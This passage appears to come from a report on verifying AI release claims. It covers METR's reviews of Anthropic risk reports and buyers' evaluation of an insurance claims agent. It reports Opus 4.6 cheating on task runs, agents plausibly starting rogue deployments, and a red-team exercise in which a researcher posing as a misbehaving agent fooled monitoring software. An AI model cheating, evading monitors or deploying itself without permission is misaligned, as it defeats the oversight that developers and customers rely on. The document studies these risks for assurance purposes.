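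### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

The first was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. They relied on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial or how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could miss more serious misbehaviour too. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR's software and its checks for cheating differed between the two models.

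METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's next review focused on that survey.

METR also noticed that the new report no longer listed an assumption from the 2025 pilot. Anthropic's argument had depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because a model might more easily sabotage a company with weaker safeguards. The argument still seemed to depend on this condition. Anyone comparing two versions of a release claim should look for missing conditions as well as changed ones.

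The private correspondence affected METR's view of the whole report. For example, Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

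Anthropic then revised its report, and METR wrote a second review of the version it received on 3 March. The changes let METR drop two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also cause it. The other was that Anthropic hadn't specified in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR still had doubts about the alignment tests and the staff survey. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first to readers because it covered the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

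### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also made a different claim about the same model. It argued that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. An AI system that could automate such work might, for example, speed up weapons research or build more powerful AI systems before anyone had made them safe.

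Anthropic first argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. It then treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that if the model couldn't automate AI research, it probably couldn't automate the others either.

The first step was hard to support with ordinary tests because Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of them for the results to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the survey questions and examined them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

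The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought this impossible would have had to choose the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%. Even if all 16 answers had been this one, they would therefore have been weak evidence that the risk was "very low".

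The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title included ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the opening lines described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but worried that this framing would encourage employees to understate what the model could do.

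At first, five of the 16 participants gave a more worrying answer. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

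METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. An employee who chose "unlikely" after misreading the question would not have had the same chance to correct their answer.

One of the five had also never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. It would have been accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The difference is small, but "none" suggests the participants were unanimous, which the survey didn't find. The claims-handling vendor would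 make the same mistake if it counted unscored test cases as correct.

METR had also made this mistake when it discussed the survey in its March review of the sabotage report. The review said all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, and METR learned otherwise only from later correspondence with Anthropic. An assessor who works from a supplier's summary can easily repeat the supplier's errors, even while criticising other parts of the evidence.

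Even with a perfect count, the survey would have had other problems. METR's earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities when they had barely used it. The sample was also small. If one in ten of the company's researchers had thought a replacement likely, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 19% chance of including none of them.

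METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument. A model could be dangerous without automating all AI research. If humans only chose the overall direction and the model did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could still speed up enormously. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had not argued for this, and METR lacked the expertise in areas such as biology to investigate it.

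METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish it. From that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did the model's months of public use without credible reports of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Further evidence that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not sufficient on its own.

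This matters more for later models than for Opus 4.6, because a survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance is unlikely to give much warning when a model is dangerous. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended more participants, more neutral wording and a description of how much each participant had used the model.

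Anthropic's immediate corrections were much narrower. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR removed two issues from its updated review on that basis but kept its main objections to the survey.

### A joint review of four companies

METR tried different terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026 after a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including full chains of thought, and confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI between mid-February and mid-March instead of waiting for a particular release.

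The companies could decide which of their confidential facts METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR therefore had more editorial independence than in its reviews of Anthropic's February reports, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

In another respect, the joint exercise had weaker terms than the earlier reviews. Anthropic had let METR tell the public that those reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. In the joint exercise, any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't rule out that another company took part and left when it disliked the results.

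METR was unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. It argued against redactions only when it thought them fairly important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusions. Some details that supported those conclusions were also removed without a specific notice.

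METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But it also concluded that the agents couldn't have made such deployments very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

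### The August 2026 Risk Report

When Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August, thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not. METR still published reviews of two sections, with very different levels of access for each.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

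The second review took far more work. Anthropic had written that its models had not yet reached the threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, which it defines as doubling the pace of AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and other data and interviewing employees. It concluded, as described earlier, that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

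METR published a longer study of the speed-up alongside this review. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider with access only to released models could easily have missed this. As thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone could look at the public models and argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, but the scores of the unreleased models contradict that argument. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

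The cause of the change is harder to establish. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. Its best guess was that AI systems' help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than they should. The published evidence includes estimates from employees using the best internal model, who said it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and in May METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on the same kind of self-assessment.

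More access made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to check. Readers of the May review can see the exact wording of the survey options and judge whether METR's criticism is fair, but they can't check the 80% figure in the same way.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

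### Chemical and biological risks

The worst lapse to become public in this period was in an area METR hadn't reviewed. METR examined neither of the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 Risk Report. While METR was checking the survey in March, the filters against biological weapons were still off on the contractor platforms described earlier. A buyer should therefore check what a review covered before relying on its conclusions.

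A later review by another group, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, uses only public evidence to examine Anthropic's claim that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that it probably couldn't, but objected that the claim depended heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts. Only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in one automated biology test had received 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may have understated its ability.

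The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its confidential evidence on these risks. For some other risks, such as those from models acting autonomously, it had let outsiders examine a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1. The reviewers cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example of what a third party could do with more access.

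### The missing compliance review

It would be much easier to check whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check whether the right people had approved each Risk Report, whether the company had published it on time, and whether the board had received it with the internal feedback, but would not judge whether the models were safe.

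No such review appears to be public. Anthropic's log of updates to the policy, last revised in May 2026, doesn't list one. The company promised to commission the review but didn't promise to publish it, so it may have a report that outsiders haven't seen. Until it publishes one, a customer can't count the promise as evidence that the company followed its procedures.

The closest public substitute is a check Anthropic carried out on itself in 2024. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures to meet the full letter of the policy's first version. For example, it completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that all the failures posed minimal risk. Reporting a three-day delay suggests careful checking, but Anthropic still decided which failures to look for and how serious they were.

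### Whether reviews came before release

None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out before the company had started using the models they covered.

| Claim reviewed | Model in use since | METR's review published |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
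| Misalignment in models in use on 15 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 or earlier | October 2026 |
| Automated research by the same models | 15 July 2026 or earlier | November 2026 |

During the pilot, METR finished its review before Anthropic published the risk report, so the company could correct mistakes before the public read them. METR criticised claims in the later reports weeks or months after publication, and readers could have relied on those claims in the meantime.

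Some outside work happens before release, including for other developers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR also used an assurance checklist in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. A test at this stage can still affect the decision to release, but testing what a model can do is narrower than reviewing a developer's whole argument that the risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues reviewed such an argument for Google DeepMind, in their work on its safety case about scheming.

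Outsiders can also test a safeguard directly, at any time. In an exercise described in the same progress report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that with this access the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that it would therefore be very hard for current models to beat them.

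Late reviews are a particular problem when developers replace their models quickly. METR's May review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. Anthropic had finished training two more internal models by the time METR published its November review, which covered the models in use in July.

However, holding the same reviews earlier would not have been enough. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it again relied partly on the model's record since release. A reviewer on the day of release would not have that record, so they would need much stronger evidence from the developer or would have to report that the claim was still unproven.

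## How buyers check claims before and after purchase

The insurance company's claims department has to decide about version 4.2 within weeks, and nobody will publish a long review of a claims-handling agent, as METR did for Anthropic's models. The department can send the vendor a questionnaire, read the vendor's documents, check its certificates and audit reports, test the agent itself, and negotiate a right to inspect the vendor's records. The evidence gets stronger and more expensive in roughly that order.

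### Questionnaires and documents

Before asking the vendor anything, the department should write down what it wants the agent to do. In *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, the research group TAIRC argues for starting with this record, which should cover the exact task, the people affected, the decisions that must stay with staff, and what would count as an improvement on the current process. Without it, the vendor can demonstrate whatever the agent does best, and the buyer has nothing to compare the demonstration with. While writing the record, the insurance company might discover that it also wants the agent to handle travel insurance, which the approval of version 4.2 doesn't cover.

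A buyer can send a questionnaire in an afternoon, but the answers are the vendor's unverified claims, and a salesperson may have written them. Questionnaires work best when they ask for specific facts that can be checked. Every vendor will answer yes to "Do you test for accuracy?" It is more useful to ask, for example, how many times the vendor ran the full test on the 28 September build and who scored the results. An assessor can later compare the answer with the logs. If the contract includes the answers, a false one also gives the buyer grounds for a complaint.

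The vendor's documents contain more detail. The most useful check on them is to compare the version, settings and dates in each document with the product on offer, which the buyer can do without technical skill. TAIRC suggests that the file is complete when a qualified reviewer who never saw the sales presentation could reconstruct the purchasing decision from the written record. The file is incomplete if, for example, the only evidence that the filter stays on is something an engineer said in a meeting.

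### How to read a certificate or an audit report

With a certificate or an audit report, someone outside the vendor has examined something, and the buyer has to find out what it was.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The auditor checks whether the vendor has a procedure for assessing risks and correcting failures, and whether staff use it. The audit does not measure the error rate of any particular version, and the vendor can release dozens of versions under the same certificate. The certificate therefore gives some support to claims about the vendor's process but almost none to claims about results.

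Accounting firms write **SOC 2** reports under the American accountancy profession's rules. The reports cover a service company's controls, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every software change. Security is the only compulsory subject, so a report might not cover the accuracy of the service. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report covers whether they also worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

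**STAR for AI** is a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that keeps a public registry of suppliers and their assessments. According to the CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a supplier reaches Level 1 by filling in a standard questionnaire about its own controls. It can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted if software has validated the answers, but this involves no third-party audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which extends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or a certificate for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. For the two certificate routes, the auditor must submit the result, according to the CSA's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). "STAR-listed" in a brochure could refer to either level, and a buyer can look up the supplier's registry entry to find out which.

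Suppose the claims-handling vendor sends all three. The table shows what the department might find if it reads past the logos.

| Document | What the department finds | Bearing on the release claim |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The scope is fraud-detection software developed in Dublin; another office develops the claims agent | None |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report: period | January to June 2026; the vendor tested and approved version 4.2 in October and November | Weak support, if the same staff and procedures were still in place |
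| SOC 2 Type 2 report: exceptions | 3 of 25 sampled software changes had no recorded approval | Counts against the claim that the vendor reviews every change |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report: exclusions | The auditor left out the laboratory that hosts the language model | None for the hosted model |
| STAR for AI listing | Level 1 | The vendor's own word |

Scope is the quickest thing to check, and checking it rules out many documents. Dates take more judgement. When an audit period ended months ago, vendors often send a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since, but this is the vendor's own statement and doesn't extend the audit.

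An exception isn't necessarily a reason to reject a vendor. Three missing approvals might all come from one week when the usual approver was ill, and the vendor's explanation may show how it handles mistakes. A sample without exceptions also doesn't prove that every change was approved. If the auditor had found approvals for all 25 sampled changes, up to 11% of all changes could still lack one, at 95% confidence.

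SOC 2 reports usually include a list of controls that the customer must operate, and many readers skip it. If the list includes restricting who can switch off an AI agent's payment filter, but an insurance company using the agent lets every technician switch it off, the auditor's favourable opinion doesn't cover the way the company runs the agent.

A certificate for a particular product would be more useful to this buyer than one for the organisation that makes it. Participants in a March 2026 workshop run by techUK, the British technology trade body, saw momentum towards product certificates, according to its *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026). The agent standard AIUC-1, which includes quarterly retests, is a step towards them.

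### Testing the agent on the buyer's own files

The department has thousands of closed insurance claims that the vendor has never seen, each with a final settlement. It can draw a random sample, run version 4.2 on it with the payment filter on and one attempt per case, and count the serious errors under the vendor's own definition. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is:

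(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 cases. A buyer who accepts the agent only after about 3,000 clean cases will therefore accept an agent at the limit, or a worse one, no more than 5% of the time. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% probability of being good enough, which would also depend on how good such agents usually are. For small rates, there is a convenient approximation:

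cases needed ≈ 3 ÷ rate

If the agent makes one serious error in 3,000 cases, its measured error rate is 0.033%, a third of the limit. But the upper end of the plausible range for its true rate rises to about 0.16%, so the department can no longer rule out a true rate above the limit.

The department should have decided before it started whether to add more cases at this point. If it accepts an agent that handles 3,000 cases without an error, and also accepts one that makes a single error and then gets another 1,750 cases right, it will accept an agent whose error rate is at the limit about 7.6% of the time. To keep this risk at 5%, it has to commit to all 4,750 cases from the beginning. The table compares three such plans.

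| Cases | Serious errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.05% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three plans protect the buyer equally well, but the smallest is the most likely to reject a good agent. A vendor that believes its agent is close to the limit therefore has good reason to ask for a larger test and help pay for it.

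The vendor's own test could reduce the work. If the department finds no serious errors in 3,000 cases and the vendor found one in 2,000, the combined result is one in 5,000, with an upper limit of about 0.095%. This just meets the standard, but only if the vendor's files resemble the department's, both teams scored in the same way, and the vendor hasn't left out a worse test run.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the test cases resemble real use, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose the agent makes serious errors on 0.02% of ordinary claims and 1% of storm claims. In a year when storms cause 2% of claims, its overall rate is about 0.04%, well below the limit. If a bad winter raises that share to 30%, the rate rises to about 0.31%, although neither the agent nor its settings have changed. A larger sample from the quiet year wouldn't solve this, so the department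 needs to test storm claims separately or let people handle them.

The cases must also be independent. Fifty insurance claims from the same hailstorm, all with invoices from the same repair firm, are closer to one trial than to fifty, because misreading that firm's invoice format could cause errors in all of them. Running 300 cases ten times also doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials.

If scorers catch only 80% of serious errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper limit of 0.125% on the serious error rate, rather than the 0.1% it would support if they caught every one. Software can pick out suspicious cases for specialists to review, as in the assessor's examination. If there are 90 such cases and each takes 15 minutes, the specialists need about 23 hours, plus some time to check a sample of the rest.

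The vendor shouldn't see the test cases. According to TAIRC, a 2025 memorandum from the US government's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-22, similarly recommends that federal agencies base their continuing independent evaluations on data that resembles real use and is unavailable to the vendor. For this agent, even a private test sends policyholders' details to the laboratory that hosts the model, so the company needs an agreement about what the laboratory may keep. TAIRC also warns that a buyer, like a vendor, can choose the wrong measure or an unrepresentative sample.

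After the purchase, the department can keep testing at modest cost. If it rechecks 250 randomly chosen proposals a month, within a year it will have another 3,000 cases, from current work instead of old files. It should start a new count whenever the vendor or the laboratory changes something important.

### The error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised

Buyers can use the same arithmetic to judge figures that they could never test themselves. Pieces Technologies, which settled with the Texas attorney general over its AI summaries for hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, as Healthcare Dive reported. The two limits are the same number. To support it with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 independent summaries without any such error. One error in that sample would raise the upper limit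 to about 1.6 in 100,000.

If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Software could screen them much faster, but the result would depend on how many errors it missed. A hospital that checked 3,000 summaries by hand and found no errors could conclude only that the error rate was likely to be no more than about 0.1%, which is 100 times the advertised rate.

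The hospital could still ask how many summaries the company had checked, and how. If the company had checked 20,000, even a perfect score couldn't support the advertised rate at this level of confidence. The lowest rate it could support is about 15 in 100,000.

No court found that the figure was false, and Pieces stood by it. The company and the attorney general agreed on an assurance of voluntary compliance and asked a district court to approve it in late August 2024. Rangel (2024) explains in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the state will periodically monitor whether Pieces complies. Pieces also has to tell customers about harms and misuses that it knows of or could reasonably know of. The company emphasised that this was not a financial settlement. A hospital that had bought the product because of the advertised rate would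 probably have had to seek compensation under its own contract.

### Putting the release claim into the contract

The insurance company can first attach the vendor's release claim to the contract and have the vendor warrant it, which means promising that it is true and accepting consequences if it isn't. The vendor should be willing to warrant that it ran the October test as described and reported every run, because it controls both. It will be more reluctant to warrant that the agent will make serious errors on fewer than 0.1% of the company's insurance claims next year, because that depends partly on the weather and the policyholders.

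A warranty of future performance also needs an agreed way to measure it. The company could use its monthly rechecks and set the trigger at seven serious errors in 3,000 cases. An agent exactly at the limit would reach seven only about 3% of the time, so the vendor would seldom have to pay because of bad luck. After the purchase, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which needs at least seven errors to show that the agent isn't good enough, whereas the vendor earlier needed a sample of 3,000 cases with no errors to show that it was. Between one and six errors would not be enough to show either, so the contract should specify what happens then, such as a larger sample at shared cost.

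#### Notice of changes

The approval of version 4.2 lapses if the hosted model changes, so the company needs to hear about changes quickly. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, has published terms that a private buyer could adapt. Its clause for language-model systems took effect on 19 October 2026. The table combines deadlines from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

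| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 days in advance |
| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| A change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance | Within 7 days |
| The contractor learns that it has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours |
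| A security incident affects government data in the system | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

A private contract should also cover new AI features in products the buyer already has. Attendees at the techUK workshop heard that suppliers regularly switch on AI in existing products, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge and often without contract terms that cover it.

#### Duties for the vendor's own suppliers

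The vendor can give notice of a change to the hosted model only if the laboratory tells the vendor about it. Under the GSA clause, the main contractor remains responsible even when it doesn't control the model, so it has a strong reason to obtain matching promises from the laboratory. It must also pass on ("flow down") certain duties to its subcontractors.

There was disagreement over which suppliers should have these duties. Contractors commented on two drafts of the clause, and their trade association PSC (2026) objected that the second would impose unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the vendor and may not know that the vendor uses its model. An Nvidia executive argued that the duties should apply to whoever handles the data rather than whoever created the model. In the final version, they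 apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet these subcontractors, but it may rely on their own statements and existing certificates, so a weak certificate can be reused as evidence further down the supply chain.

The insurance company can't make the laboratory sign anything, but it can ask the vendor for a copy of the laboratory's promises about version names, notice and retirement dates. If the laboratory has promised nothing, the vendor's warranty about the hosted model is a financial guarantee whose value depends on whether the vendor could pay.

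#### The right to inspect

An inspection clause lets the buyer check what the vendor has supplied against the underlying records. The insurance company might ask for one inspection a year, plus another after any serious incident, with access to test logs, scoring sheets, approval records and the history of the filter's settings. Vendors will reasonably object to a customer seeing other customers' files. The usual compromise is for an independent assessor to inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the release claim holds. The vendor shouldn't choose the assessor alone.

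Under the GSA clause, the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. If an agent works in several steps, the contractor must also provide a summary of the recorded steps, including in an administrative audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The insurance company could use such a trail to check whether the payment filter examined a particular claim, without visiting the vendor's office.

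A right to inspect costs little to include in a contract and may discourage a vendor from exaggerating, but it produces no evidence until someone uses it. The buyer should therefore budget for at least one inspection when it signs.

#### Remedies

If a warranty proves false, the buyer needs remedies more practical than a lawsuit. The insurance company could ask for the right to suspend the agent immediately, return to the previous version, have the agent repaired and retested at the vendor's expense, and end the contract with a refund if the vendor fails to do so. The insurer also needs to settle who compensates a policyholder whose valid claim the agent helped to refuse.

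The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. If the government terminates the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the affected order. The clause is much weaker on accuracy. The final version replaces an earlier draft's "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). This duty doesn't set an error rate that the buyer can enforce, so an agency that wants one would have to negotiate it separately.

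### What governments ask for

Governments are large customers and publish their requirements, so their experience gives some idea of what buyers can obtain. The main American rule on documents for language models is memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which OMB's director issued in December 2025. It requires agencies to put compliance with two principles into new contracts: models should be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. The memorandum was not meant as a general safety rule, and its documentation requirements reflect this.

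In every solicitation for a language model, agencies must request at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides or other resources for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can also ask about training, system prompts, filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to the model. The agency must request information even when the model is only part of a larger product. But Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get only what the original developer is willing to share. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

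Under the memorandum, agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should also add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

Individual departments have turned it into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) made it a mandatory procurement policy in May. In October, the Pentagon issued standard contract language that gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

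None of the four items in the minimum package has to come from a third party, so an agency could receive them all and still have no independent evidence that the model performs as the vendor claims. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The earlier memorandum, M-25-22, comes closer to what the insurance company needs. According to TAIRC, M-25-22 directs agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable and calls for vendors' test results to be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce where practicable.

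British guidance gives departments more discretion. The UK government's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*, a policy note for central government bodies, offers optional questions about suppliers' use of AI, which departments may include in tenders for information only. The note applies to purchases under 2015 regulations that newer legislation has replaced for most new procurements. The government's AI Playbook, a general guide to using AI in the public sector, goes further on testing. The law firm Gowling WLG interprets it as saying that buyers should collect evidence of tests for accuracy, bias and unintended outcomes, and run acceptance tests that reflect operational use.

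### Whether buyers get it

The evidence is thin but mostly discouraging. Participants at the techUK workshop reported that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them. The participants considered most vendors' disclosures inadequate and thought buyers lacked the bargaining power or technical knowledge to demand better ones. The workshop was a half-day meeting of vendors, buyers, lawyers and consultants, so it can't show how common these problems are. Its criticism is still notable because a trade body for technology suppliers published it.

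In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. None of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which testing requirements or data-rights terms had worked. Their policies didn't require it, although the Office of Management and Budget had told agencies to share such knowledge through a common website. All four agreed to change this.

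Some officials also told GAO that they had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. A regional insurer would probably have even more trouble finding someone who can judge a test report. The GAO study can't show whether the latest rules have helped, because the contracts it reviewed predate both M-26-04 and the GSA clause.

### Buyers without power or expertise

A small buyer might reasonably find most of this advice unrealistic. It can't assemble 3,000 relevant cases, has no one who can read a SOC 2 report, and will receive the vendor's standard contract with no invitation to negotiate. If it asks for an inspection, the vendor can sell to someone else.

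Small buyers can solve part of this problem by working together. Suppose ten regional insurers use the same agent. If each tests it on 300 of its own closed claims and finds no serious errors, each can support an upper limit of only about 1% on the rate of serious errors. If they pool the cases under one assessor, they have 3,000 clean results and can support a limit of 0.1% for their combined business. Splitting the bill for a $60,000 examination would also reduce each insurer's share to $6,000, and a vendor will find it harder to ignore ten customers than one.

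The pooled figure is an average, so it may not fit a member whose business is unusual. If an insurer with many farm customers faces a true rate of 0.5%, its own 300 cases would still show no problems about 22% of the time. Each member should therefore compare its mix of claims with the group's and test unusual kinds separately. The assessor should hold the files because the insurers compete with one another.

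Shared reports require even less coordination. A supplier that completes one good assessment can show it to hundreds of customers, and a small buyer can look up a STAR for AI entry without contacting the vendor. But a shared report covers a standard configuration, so each buyer still has to compare its own settings and uses with those in the report. This is much easier than repeating the assessment.

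Sector guides can supply some of the missing expertise. In Britain, the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, publishes *AI Buyers Guidance*, which directs public buyers to the UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* for advice on each stage of a purchase. An insurance association could similarly publish a one-page definition of a serious error, a standard test plan and a model contract with notice periods taken from GSA. GAO's findings suggest that such resources depend on members recording and sharing what they learn.

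Even with these checks, a small insurer has little influence over the laboratory that built the language model, and the vendor may refuse every request. TAIRC suggests that buyers with limited means can instead limit what they use the system for. The insurer could let the agent summarise files and draft letters while staff continue to decide every claim, or let it decide only claims under $1,000. Errors on these small claims cost less and are easier for staff to reverse, so the insurer can accept weaker evidence than it would need for the full approved use.

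## How insurers check claims before covering them

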